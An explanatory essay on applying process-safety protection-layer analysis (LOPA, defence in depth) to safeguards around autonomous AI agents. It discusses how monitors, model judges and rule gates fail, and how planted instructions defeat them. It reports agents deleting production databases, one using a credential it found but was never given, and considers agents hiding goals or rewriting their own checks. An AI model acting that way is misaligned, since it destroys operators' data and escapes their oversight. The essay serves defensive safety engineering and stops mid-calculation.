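# Independent protection layers and defence in depth for autonomous software agents

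## Background: protection layers in industry and safeguards around a software agent

Defence in depth is the use of several safeguards against the same harm, so that the harm occurs only if all of them fail. An independent protection layer is a safeguard that can stop a given accident by itself, whatever started the accident and whether or not the other safeguards work. Nuclear engineers made defence in depth a principle of reactor design. Chemical engineers defined independent protection layers precisely in the 1990s because they had to decide how many safeguards each plant needed.

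An AI agent is a model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human involvement between actions. It can delete files, send messages, change databases and pay invoices, so its builders add instructions, filters, permissions and approval steps as safeguards. They argue that each safeguard misses only some of the dangerous actions, so several in a row should miss very few. Process engineers use the same argument for chemical plants, where it holds under conditions that they have spent some thirty years writing down.

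### Layers of protection analysis

A chemical process usually has many safeguards, including the design of the vessels, the ordinary control system, alarms, automatic shutdowns, relief valves, and dikes to hold a spill. People used to debate whether these were enough, and the loudest or most persistent person sometimes won, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001). Several companies wanted a better method and separately developed layers of protection analysis, or LOPA, during the 1990s. At a conference in Atlanta in October 1997, their engineers agreed that the method needed a common text, which led to the 2001 book.

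The analyst considers one cause and one consequence at a time. The cause is the initiating event, which AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, defines as the smallest combination of failures or errors that sets the sequence going. The consequence is a specific harm, such as an overflow of petrol or the rupture of a particular vessel. Between the two stand the protection layers. Course material from Purdue University lays the sequence out as a simplified event tree: wherever a layer works, the branch ends with no accident, and the accident lies at the end of the one path on which every layer fails. Its frequency is therefore

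f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

where f₀ is the frequency of the initiating event, in events per year, and each PFD is a layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work on an occasion when the plant needs it.

Take a petrol storage tank that operators fill by watching an automatic level gauge. The initiating event is that the gauge sticks while the level goes on rising. The British regulator and the fuel industry wrote guidance for tank overflows after an explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* they allow nobody to claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system. A year has 8,760 hours, so that comes to 0.088 failures a year, which an analyst would round to 0.1, or once in ten years. Now put two layers behind the gauge, with failure probabilities chosen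 for illustration. One is a high-level alarm with its own sensor, at which an operator closes the inlet valve; it fails one time in ten. The other is an automatic shut-off with its own sensor, logic and valve, and it fails one time in a hundred. Then

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

which is one overflow from this cause in ten thousand years. Since the method works in powers of ten, the multiplication amounts to adding exponents. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, grumble that nobody needs software for 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, which happens to be the sum here. Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the 2001 book, and they present the output as an order-of-magnitude estimate and no more.

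The analyst then compares the result with a target. For a scenario that could kill up to fifty people, the British guidance treats a frequency between once in ten thousand years and once in a hundred thousand years as tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Assuming that every overflow kills, the tank in the example is at the upper edge of that band even before the analyst adds other causes of an overflow, such as a wrong filling time, a transfer to the wrong tank or a failure to stop the pump. Each cause needs its own calculation, and the total has to meet the target. The full formula can also include the probability of circumstances that are not layers, such as the tank being filled when the gauge sticks or the escaping vapour igniting.

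Engineers also use the formula in reverse, to work out how reliable a layer must be. Without the automatic shut-off, the tank would overflow once in a hundred years. If the target is once in ten thousand years, engineers specify that the shut-off may fail on no more than one demand in a hundred.

Tank 912 at Buncefield had roughly the arrangement in the example. According to the University of Michigan's *Safety Module 2* (2021), the gauge stopped registering the level, its alarms did not sound, and the independent high-level switch neither sounded its own alarm nor stopped the filling. About 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed before the vapour ignited. The fire burned for five days and, as Bridges and colleagues recount, the accident cost around £1 billion. It killed no one, probably because it happened early on a Sunday morning. Although one accident cannot show that a calculated frequency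 was wrong, Buncefield illustrates an easy mistake in counting protection layers. An alarm that takes its reading from the gauge does not protect against a failure of the gauge, and the British guidance gives no credit for it in that scenario.

### Layers, demands and common causes

AIChE defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can keep a scenario from reaching its consequence "independent of the initiating event or the action of any other layer". It also requires other attributes, including auditability and control over changes. A safeguard that lacks them may still be worth having, but it doesn't count as a factor in the multiplication.

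A demand is an occasion when the plant needs a layer to act, such as when the petrol passes the high-level mark or the pressure in a vessel exceeds the setting of its relief valve. Between demands the layer is idle, so a fault in it can go unnoticed until a test or the next demand reveals it. Ordinary control works all the time, and its failure starts the sequence that the layers must stop. The formula therefore uses a frequency of failure per year for the gauge, but a probability of failure on demand for the alarm and for the shut-off. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, makes a similar distinction between safety functions that operate on demand and those that operate continuously; the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces its 2003 edition.

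The probability of failure on demand has to cover everything whose failure would disable the layer, and Bridges and colleagues find this rule the hardest to teach. Their example is the relief valve, which often has block valves on either side that maintenance crews shut before removing it. Several companies found that the relief valves themselves had a failure probability between 0.001 and 0.02, while the probability that someone had left a block valve shut, under a tag certifying it as open, was about 0.01 to 0.04. A relief valve alone is normally assigned a probability of 0.01. With block valves and ordinary tagging, the committee behind the industry's 2015 guidelines raised this to 0.1 until the site proves by independent audit that its crews do better, or installs something more reliable than a tag. The higher figure accounts for a human error that is not on the relief valve's data sheet,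 and it lowers the risk reduction from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10.

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more layers from one shared cause. Layers that can fail this way fail together more often than the product of their separate failure probabilities predicts. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes two flow sensors that plug at the same time despite having separate connections to the pipe, because the same fluid runs past both. Plugging can also disable a relief valve along with the sensors meant to back it up. Human causes include using one bypass switch that disables several devices and repeating the same calibration error on every sensor in a set.

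Analysts do overlook dependence between protection layers. When the British regulator reviewed early LOPA studies of tank overfilling after Buncefield, it found errors that included complete neglect of common-cause equipment failures and double counting of human operators' contributions. Bridges and colleagues count each work group, such as the operators on one shift, no more than once in the same scenario.

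### The control system and the system that shuts the plant down

Process plants separate the automatic system that runs the process from the one that stops it. The basic process control system reads sensors and continuously adjusts valves and pumps to keep temperatures, flows and levels where the operators want them. The safety instrumented system normally takes no action, but when a measurement passes a limit, it moves the process to a safe state, usually by shutting something down. The IEC 61511 standard governs how companies design, test and modify the safety system, but the control system does not have to meet it.

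In practice, engineers program protective functions into the control system as well. The Kenexis example is a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid as it flows through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes overheat and can burst. If they contain water, a burst damages some equipment, but in a refinery unit that holds hydrogen and hydrogen sulphide at more than 1,000 pounds per square inch, it could easily kill people. The safety system therefore cuts off the fuel when the flow drops. A full shutdown is expensive because the operators must then purge the firebox, relight it and perhaps restart a distillation column. Since the tubes take some time to fail, many companies delay the shutdown and let the control system first turn the burner down to a minimum flame, which keeps the heater safe until the flow returns. This makes the plant safer, and the company would like credit for the reduced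 risk.

IEC 61511 allows credit for a control-system layer but caps its risk reduction at 10, which means a probability of failure on demand no lower than 0.1. The cap reflects how companies build and maintain control systems. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* justifies a companion limit, a minimum claimable rate of one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, on the grounds that small changes to a control system's hardware and software may not get the strict review that a safety system would. A good operating record does not justify claiming a lower rate. This seems right, since the record covers the system as it was before the latest modification. The cap also follows from how the standard classifies functions, because a function claiming a reduction of more than 10 would enter the lowest grade of safety function, and the company would have to build and maintain it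 as one.

Under IEC 61511, the analyst may also credit at most one layer that runs through the control system if that system started the sequence, and at most two if something else did. Suppose the heater loses flow because its flow-control loop has failed. The analyst may count either the minimum-flame function or the operator's response to a high-temperature alarm that the control system displays. Only the alarm is a serious candidate, because the minimum-flame function relies on the same flow sensor as the failed loop. If the flow stops because a pump with a simple on-off switch in the field has broken down, the analyst may count both.

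This restriction exists because the functions share a processor. Marszal's fault-tree calculations, which trace how combinations of component failures produce an accident, support the limit of two. They show that functions sharing only the central processor can together reach a risk reduction of 100, but that the processor keeps them from reaching 1,000. For illustration, assume that each function fails on one demand in ten for reasons of its own, and that the processor fails on one in a thousand. Two functions then fail together with a probability of about 0.011, where simple multiplication gives 0.010, a difference that LOPA can ignore. Three fail together with a probability of about 0.002, where multiplication gives 0.001. With three functions, the processor contributes as much to the probability of failure as all the separate parts combined, and adding more functions cannot bring that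 probability below 0.001.

A backup controller does not solve the problem. Control-system vendors sell backup controllers as redundancy, but the Kenexis podcast stresses that a "hot standby" takes over only after diagnostics detect a fault in the main controller. If the fault goes undetected, the faulty controller stays in charge. The two controllers also share firmware and the backplane, the board into which the cards plug, and under a note in IEC 61511, they do not count as independent controllers.

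There is still disagreement about how much protection layers can share. Marszal accepts a common processor as long as the sensors, the input and output cards and the valves are separate. Bridges and colleagues also want separate processors, with only the backplane shared. The simplest option in the British guidance is stricter than either, because it gives no credit to anything that runs through the control system if that system started the sequence. When layers are not independent, Bridges and colleagues say the analyst should use a fault tree or an event tree instead of LOPA, since both show the shared parts explicitly.

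### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

The nuclear industry developed its own form of layered protection, in which engineers start with physical barriers around the radioactive material (the fuel pellet, the metal cladding, the cooling circuit and the containment building) and then protect those barriers. In 1996, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency set out five successive levels of protection: preventing abnormal operation, detecting and correcting it, controlling the accidents the designers planned for, containing severe accidents, and limiting the effects of a radioactive release outside the plant. The levels differ in purpose as well as equipment, so if one fails, the next can still work. The list of levels does not include the calculations that LOPA adds.

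The British psychologist James Reason gave defence in depth its best-known image, in which each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. The next slice stops most hazards that get through the one before it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes move, open and close as people make mistakes, equipment wears and managers change their priorities. Some come from errors made at the moment of the accident. Others are latent, created by a design or staffing decision years earlier, and one such decision can open holes in several slices at once. The image shows why several imperfect safeguards are better than one, but it can't be used to work out how often the holes line up. People who use it to argue for adding slices tend to assume that the holes fall at random.

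### Safeguards around a software agent

A software agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that calls it. The program sends the model the task, standing instructions and a list of available tools, all as text. The model replies with text that may contain a tool call, which is a proposed action such as running a command, sending a message or changing a database. If it does, the program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished, which may take several hundred calls.

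Suppose a company asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records, and the agent proposes a command that would delete the live customer table. The cause might be a confusing table name, or an instruction that an attacker planted in a document the agent processed. Developers commonly use the following safeguards against such commands.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the builder places before the task. Here it might forbid deleting live data. Safety training is the part of training in which the developer rewards the model for being cautious and refusing harmful requests, so that it is less likely to propose the command.

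Other safeguards examine the proposed action. A model judge is a language model that reads the action and decides whether it may run. A rule gate is a fixed program that allows or blocks tool calls using written rules rather than a model. For example, it might reject every command that deletes a table. With human approval, the program pauses before certain calls until a person accepts or rejects them.

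Permissions and sandboxes restrict what a command can do once it runs. Permissions are the rights that a database, operating system or online service grants to the agent's account. An account that can only read the customer table cannot delete it, whatever command the agent issues. A sandbox is an enclosed computing environment that confines the effects of the agent's actions, such as a virtual machine with no network connection and a copy of the data. The last layer is the backup, a separate copy of the data from which the company can restore the table. A backup does not prevent a deletion, but it can limit the harm to an afternoon's disruption when permanent loss of the data could have closed the business.

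The argument for combining these safeguards into a stack, the set of layers deployed together, uses the same formula as LOPA. Much of its appeal is that no single component has to be good. In an invented example, the agent proposes a destructive command in one task out of a thousand despite its system prompt and safety training, and the model judge, the rule gate and the human approver each let through one dangerous command in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one destructive command run per million tasks. For a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day, the three checks would reduce destructive commands from ten a day to one every hundred days. By the same calculation, a fourth check that also misses one in ten would reduce them to one every thousand days.

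The joint miss rate of the stack is the share of dangerous actions that every layer lets through, and in this argument it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. That figure is right only if the approver catches nine out of ten of the dangerous commands that the judge and the gate have both passed. Catching nine out of ten dangerous commands in general does not guarantee this. If the commands that get past the judge and the gate also look harmless to a person, and the approver accepts them all, the joint miss rate is 0.01, and the company loses a table every ten days.

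## What carries over from process safety to software agents, and what does not

The argument for stacking an agent's safeguards uses arithmetic from chemical plant safety, and since 2024 several groups of safety engineers have examined whether it applies to agents. They largely agree that whatever stops an agent should be separate from the agent and simpler than it. They disagree about how much credit the other layers deserve and whether anyone can quantify it.

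### Guardrails and the order of controls

AI developers tend to call any safeguard on a model a guardrail. John McDermid and other safety engineers at the University of York objected to the word in a December 2024 white paper, *AI Guardrails*. The university's accompanying notice, *New white paper* (2024), asks whether the image is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. A roadside guardrail stops a car regardless of why the driver lost control. A database permission works the same way, because it blocks a forbidden action whatever led the agent to attempt it. A system prompt is also called a guardrail, but it works only if the model follows it.

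McDermid's group offers a five-level order of controls instead. Occupational safety has a similar ranking, usually with these five levels: eliminating a hazard, substituting something less dangerous, engineering controls such as machine guards, administrative controls such as training and procedures, and protective equipment. Controls higher in the order depend less on somebody behaving well every time. For the agent that removes duplicate customer records, the top level would roughly mean keeping it away from the live table. Failing that, the agent could write a list of duplicates for an ordinary program to merge. Below that come a rule gate, then the system prompt and the approval procedure, and finally the backup. Starting near the bottom is tempting because adding a paragraph to a prompt takes almost no effort.

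The white paper also warns against guarding a model with another copy of itself. If an agent mistakes a planted sentence for a genuine instruction, a second copy may well make the same mistake when it judges the resulting action. The petrol tank alarm that took its reading from the stuck gauge had a similar weakness.

### Trusting a model and guarding it

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses "assurance" in the engineering sense of a justified claim that harmful failures will stay below some bound, such as one in a million demands. Designers of critical computer systems typically need fewer than one failure in a billion. Testing alone cannot establish such a low rate, so they also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody has that understanding of a large neural network, whose behaviour developers obtain by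 experiment on a finite set of examples.

One response is to make the model itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and automated examination. The other is to take little or no credit for the model and surround it with simpler components that check what it does. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second, though they place real systems on a spectrum according to how much credit the designer takes for the model. They point out that engineers used the second approach long before language models, when they had to use commercial software of uncertain pedigree in critical systems.

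Safety then depends on the guard. A system is assuredly guarded if there is strong evidence that the guard will prevent the harm whatever the AI component does, and unassuredly guarded if that evidence is missing, often because the guard also uses machine learning. For example, a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting a cyclist must first detect the cyclist, and the only practical way to do that is with another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept such a guard but have a simpler or different component guard it in turn, and so on until the last component is conventionally engineered. If that component is simple enough to be free of faults, a stronger probability argument is possible.

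Some harms are easier to guard against in software agents than in cars, because a proposed command is text with an exact grammar. An ordinary program can establish that the command would delete a table without having to perceive anything. This advantage disappears when the harm depends on what the text means. Judging whether an email discloses a trade secret is much like judging whether the shape ahead of a car is a cyclist, and no short program can do it. There can therefore be strong assurance that an agent will not delete the customer table, but no comparable assurance that it will not leak the table's contents.

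Bloomfield and Rushby take their model for combining strong and weak layers from nuclear power. A control system keeps the reactor at its intended output. When a measurement drifts too far, a limitation system intervenes, for instance by reducing power. The shutdown system stops the reaction only if that fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that the control system lets ten excursions a year through, the limitation system corrects nine of them, and the shutdown system fails once in a thousand demands. The shutdown system is then needed once a year instead of ten times, and the expected accident frequency falls from one in a hundred years to one in a thousand. The middle layer need not be very reliable to be useful, but it should differ from the layers on either side. A model judge could serve as the middle layer in front of a strict permission system, and it would also prevent many interruptions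 to the company's tasks.

The improvement is tenfold only if the excursions that get past the limitation system are no harder for the shutdown system to handle than the others. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers cannot validate that failures are independent in this way. If two layers each miss one dangerous action in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will miss the same action about once in a million. An evaluator would need hundreds of thousands of dangerous test cases just to distinguish that rate from one in a hundred thousand. It is therefore safer to use the middle layer to reduce demands on the last layer, and to make the last layer good enough to meet the target without the middle layer's help.

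A guard can only stop what somebody has defined as an error, so Bloomfield and Rushby say guards should be used only where safety and security requirements are clear. They also describe recovery after a failure as a separate strategy, suited to new technology whose users can tolerate and learn from some mistakes, but not to irreversible harm.

### Are three layers required?

In the position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (May 2026) argue that an agent needs at least three separately certified layers to be adequately safe. Each layer has a contract that specifies what the layer assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees, with some probability, if those assumptions hold. One layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

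Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms. The user layer compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's intent and the home's policies, and rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The operational layer reads the sensors, finds that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and blocks that part of the plan. While the robot moves, the functional layer halts it if a resident steps into the corridor, and limits the force of its arm as it hands over a glass of water.

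Bensalem and colleagues argue for three stages of checking because the information each stage needs becomes available at a different time. The caregiver's wishes are known before the robot observes anything, the state of the rooms only after it has observed them, and its actual motion only while it moves. They therefore require that a check of intent finish before execution begins, that a check of the environment use observations of it, and that a check of motion use the motion itself. They consider the ways of merging two of the stages and conclude that each either breaks a requirement or still contains the missing stage in hidden form.

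That proof is only as strong as its requirements, and its exception for hidden stages makes a counterexample hard to construct, since any merged design that works can be redescribed as three stages. The requirements also exclude worst-case limits as too conservative for practical use. This may be right for a robot, because one that must never risk touching anyone cannot hand over a glass. It is often wrong for software, because many tasks need only read access, and a read-only account rules out every deletion through it before the agent has seen any rows. A deletion also has no trajectory that a third layer could correct on the way. It is still useful to ask whether each safeguard has the information it needs when it decides. A judge that sees only the command cannot determine whether "customers_old" is a discarded copy or the live table with a misleading name.

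*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, also sorts defences into three layers, but a different three: an interface layer that filters inputs, a core layer that protects memory and tools, and a runtime layer that monitors execution. These layers follow the parts of the software, and the number three has no special significance in either scheme.

The three contracts do not back each other up, because each covers a different kind of harm and the robot is safe only if all three hold. Bensalem and colleagues give the layers illustrative success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. If the layers fail independently, all three hold with a probability of 0.787, so something goes wrong in about 21% of runs. If all three instead protected against the same accident, and still failed independently, the probability of all three failing would be 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08, or 0.04%. Adding a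 contract layer of this kind covers another kind of harm, but each of the three kinds would still need backups of its own.

This difference also reverses the effect of a shared model. Bensalem and colleagues concede that when one language model underlies several layers, a single fault may defeat them all. They describe the resulting bound as too pessimistic but still valid. That is correct for their architecture, where every layer has to hold, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs than failures that are spread out. In a stack of backups, only coinciding failures cause an accident, so the same bound would be too optimistic.

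The paper's safety calculations are also inconsistent. It presents one formula as a lower bound on safety, but the formula gives 0.830 for the robot, above the exact value of 0.826. The formula is actually an upper bound because it leaves out the case in which all three layers fail. A second formula, also described as exact, gives 0.857 for the same robot because it implies that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of runs, while the calculation that gave 0.826 assumed 2%. All these inputs are illustrative, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method can estimate the real ones for an agent when each step depends on the previous steps.

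### Developers and standards bodies

AI developers have adopted defence in depth mostly without the arithmetic used in process safety. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) lists it among its core principles. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) plans two lines of defence against a model with the wrong goals. The first is training and oversight to make the model behave well, and the second is monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if it does not. This resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction between trusting and guarding. Bloomfield and Rushby note with approval that the interim scientific report for the 2024 Seoul summit on AI safety used the Swiss cheese picture. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they examine how experience with critical systems could support the safety frameworks that developers write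 for themselves. They also want developers to provide interfaces through which other companies can attach guards. The layers within such plans may still fail for the same reasons, a possibility that Leonard Dung and Florian Mai have analysed for alignment techniques.

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces, classifies AI components by how well engineers can assure the technology and by the component's role. Class I technology meets existing safety standards, Class II can meet them with additional methods, and Class III has no known set of sufficient methods. The report expects deep-learning models to fall into Class II or III. Usage levels describe the component's role and range from Level A, inside a safety-related system, to Level D, where segregation such as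 a sandbox prevents the component from influencing the safety function.

A large language model is presumably Class III. If safety depends on it as the judge, it operates at Level A, where the report has no accepted methods for Class III. At Level D, existing methods apply to every class, including models that keep learning in service. But agents may not belong at Level D. The report's example of Level C, an indirect influence on safety, is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system must act, and an agent that proposes dangerous commands does this. A strict reader could therefore put most tool-using agents at Level C, where Class III again has no accepted methods.

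The report also describes a supervision function, or safety cage, in which a conventional program computes an acceptable range of outputs and holds the AI component to it. If the range is too narrow, the AI component only imitates the conventional program and adds nothing. For redundant AI components, the report recommends diversity of development teams, training data, labelling rules and hardware. It treats independence as more achievable than Bloomfield and Rushby do, and allows developers to argue, with the help of simulation, that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, although a simulation can show this only for the conditions it covers.

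TR 5469 sets no requirements, but its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to. BSI, the British standards body, says the new specification is needed because existing general safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively. According to the scope published by the German standards body DIN in *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe. Part 3 will contain worked examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

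### Where software agents differ from process plants

Two relief valves of the same make corrode at different rates, so one may still open when the other has seized, but two copies of a rule gate contain the same code and pass the same dangerous commands every time. Engineers call such failures systematic because they come from the design, and a second copy gives no protection against them. A miss rate of one in ten for a rule gate therefore means that the same tenth of the dangerous commands in some collection always gets through, not that each command has a one-in-ten chance of getting through. The rate changes with the mix of commands, even if the gate stays the same. Language models add some randomness because they sample their output, so a model used as a judge may catch on a second reading what it missed on the first, but a blind spot that comes from training remains.

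Safety engineering still applies to software. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes how the focus of functional safety shifted from random hardware faults to systematic faults as programs replaced relays. There is a robust body of knowledge on avoiding systematic faults in conventional software, but much of it starts from a specification, which a rule gate can have and a trained model mostly lacks.

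Failure data for software agents are also limited. A LOPA analyst takes the failure probability of a relief valve from decades of experience with equipment that hardly changes. Developers replace models within months, and Bensalem and colleagues point out that the probabilities in their contracts must then be estimated again. To be 95% confident that a layer fails less than once in a million demands, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure, on demands that resemble the real ones. Software partly compensates by being easier to test. A gate can process ten thousand recorded commands in minutes, whereas nobody can overfill a petrol tank ten thousand times to test the shut-off. However, realistic sets of dangerous commands are scarce.

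Software agents need protection from accidents and also from attackers, who look for the weakest layer and may plant instructions in a document to get past it. Bensalem and colleagues cite an experiment in which leading language models failed to detect 12% of plainly out-of-domain requests, and 71% of them once they were disguised. A failure probability measured on accidental demands is therefore a poor guide to how often a layer will fail under deliberate attack. If a stack lets one attack in a thousand through at random, an attacker who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of success, and one who learns from each refusal will do better. Process plants have also been attacked. In 2017, intruders reprogrammed the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the intrusion was discovered because the controllers shut the plant down. BSI's stated scope for TS 22440 includes general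 considerations on how security threats affect safety, but LOPA has no term for an adversary.

Finally, a pump cannot edit the program that would shut it down, but a coding agent may have write access to the file that holds the gate's rules, the account that grants its permissions, or the log that a reviewer reads. An agent with no hostile purpose may still remove a failing check because it is trying to finish a task. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, separate "downstream" safety, which engineers assess for a system in its context of use, from "upstream" safety, which concerns the model in general and includes its ability to evade human control. Engineers can determine whether an agent could disable a safeguard, a downstream question about the installation, much more easily than whether it would, an upstream question about the model. A safeguard that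 the agent can rewrite does not satisfy the definition of an independent protection layer, however well the agent has behaved so far.

### The case against adding layers

Some safety researchers doubt that adding layers makes even a chemical plant safer. Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) that when a system has several defences, violating one has no visible effect. Under pressure to save time and money, each group therefore relaxes its own defence while relying on the others', until an ordinary mistake passes through all of them. The same could easily happen to an agent's safeguards. The team that maintains the gate might loosen a rule because a person approves every command anyway, while that person reads the commands faster because they expect the gate to catch the bad ones.

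Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to treating an accident as a chain of failures that a barrier can break. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she argues that many accidents in complex systems arise from interactions between components that all work as specified. For example, a rule gate might permit an agent to rename tables and to delete any table whose name begins with "temp". The agent could then give the customer table a name beginning with "temp" and delete it, even though the gate worked as specified. Neither a second gate with the same specification nor a more reliable one would prevent this.

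Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guarding nuclear sites, describes ways that redundancy can backfire. Extra components make a system more complex and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, leading to a partial meltdown. People also pay less attention when they know others are also keeping watch, and managers who believe a system is safer run it harder. Similarly, extra checks on an agent can lead people to give it access to live data that they would otherwise have withheld. A model judge is also another target for attackers, because it has its own credentials and reads text that an attacker may have written.

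Sagan concluded that planners should look for these effects before they add more redundancy, not that redundancy never works. Todd La Porte of Berkeley and other researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control found organisations in which overlapping checks worked and people actively looked for each other's errors. In software, the answer to Rasmussen's objection is partly technical. A company can run every check on every proposed command, even commands that an earlier check has blocked, and record each result. If somebody quietly weakens one layer, this shows up in the record before the others fail.

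Leveson's objection is harder to meet, because failure records don't show harmful interactions between components that all worked as intended. Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of it. They grant that guards add complexity and hazards, and they put new methods of hazard analysis for AI systems first on their research agenda. But these criticisms apply more to some safeguards than to others. Another model judge adds a component and a set of credentials, and gives the approver a reason to be less careful. Removing the agent's permission to delete tables avoids these additions and prevents it from deleting any table, including the renamed customer table.

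## Define the accident and screen the safeguards

Whether a safeguard deserves credit depends on the accident in question, so the analyst has to define the accident before judging any safeguard.

### One cause and one consequence

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, but the volume held the production data. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file to send a single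 request, and Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

Crane believed that the backups had been deleted with the volume, and so restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab on the provider's blog. The post says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies offsite.

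PocketOS had either the accident or a near miss, depending on which consequence the analyst has written down. It was a near miss if the consequence is permanent loss of the data, but the accident if the consequence is a day without reservations. The choice also affects which safeguards count, because an offsite copy that takes two days to restore prevents the permanent loss but not the day without reservations.

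Permanent loss does happen. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, published on a Russian security news site, that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, destroyed a production database it mistook for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

*LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020) includes a worksheet that shows how narrow a scenario should be. The cause is a false low-level reading that stops the pumps feeding a refinery reactor, which happens about once in ten years. The consequence is that hot liquid flows back from the reactor at 1,200 pounds per square inch and bursts the feed drum, probably killing someone. The company tolerates this no more than once in 10,000 years. The analyst credits an automatic shut-off valve with a failure probability of 0.1 and a pair of relief valves with 0.001, so the drum is expected to burst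 once in 100,000 years.

The analyst also considered three other safeguards and gave them no credit. The control system would respond to the low flow by opening a return line, which is the wrong action for this accident. Operators could not respond in time, because the drum can burst within seconds. Two check valves in the main line might well hold, but nobody inspects or tests them. The control system's response might be right for a different cause. For this reason, Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, warns that a safeguard can be a protection layer in one scenario and not in another.

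### Three causes of the same deletion

An agent might send the command that destroys a database because it made a mistake, because somebody planted an instruction in something it read, or because it is pursuing a goal it should not have. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the safeguards around the company's coding agent, divides mistakes into honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what a command will affect, and overeager behaviour, where it understands the task but goes further than the user would approve. The PocketOS agent made both kinds of mistake when it guessed that the volume belonged only to staging and used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

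Anthropic argues that the defence is to block the action whatever its cause, but blocks may fail more often for some causes than for others. In Anthropic's tests, the model judge that screens Claude Code's actions let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. The first figure rests on only about nine misses, but an analyst who used one failure probability for both kinds of action would still probably be wrong about at least one of them.

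A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions should get no credit when the accident is caused by the agent's own mistake, because there are no planted instructions to find. A check that establishes what the command will affect is much more useful. An approver learns very little from "delete volume 3d2c42fb", but has good reason to refuse if the request also shows that the volume holds every customer's live reservations.

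The filter counts as a safeguard against a planted instruction, but the attacker chooses the wording and can keep trying. A judge that reads the planted text may be misled along with the agent. Anthropic therefore removes tool results and the agent's messages from what its judge reads, leaving only the user's requests and the proposed actions. If the agent then tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation, and its judge did better in tests on overeager actions with the shorter text. But in a case like PocketOS, evidence that the volume was shared with production might appear only in the removed text.

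An agent with a goal of its own might look for the least protected route, write a false explanation for the approver or change the rules that restrain it. Safeguards count here only if they would still work while the agent tried to defeat them. Around the release of its 4.6 models, Anthropic wrote in a description of its judge that it did not see such behaviour in practice, though it tested every model for it. A company therefore has very little evidence for estimating how often this happens. A year of logs that show no such behaviour doesn't help much, because an agent that hides its goal would produce the same logs.

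### The database example

The following example and its numbers are hypothetical. A maintenance agent looks after a company's servers and databases. Its account can delete the production database, and the only backups are on the same storage volume. The cause is that the agent mistakes the production database for a disposable test copy and tries to delete it. The consequence is that the company permanently loses its data.

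Assume that this happens 10 times a year if nothing stops it, and that the company can tolerate one loss in 1,000 years from this cause. The other two causes need calculations and allowances of their own. The largest acceptable failure probability for the whole stack is then

0.001 losses per year ÷ 10 demands per year = 0.0001

or one demand in 10,000. The company has a system prompt that forbids deleting production data, a model judge, a rule gate and human approval. It assigns each a failure probability of 0.1 and calculates

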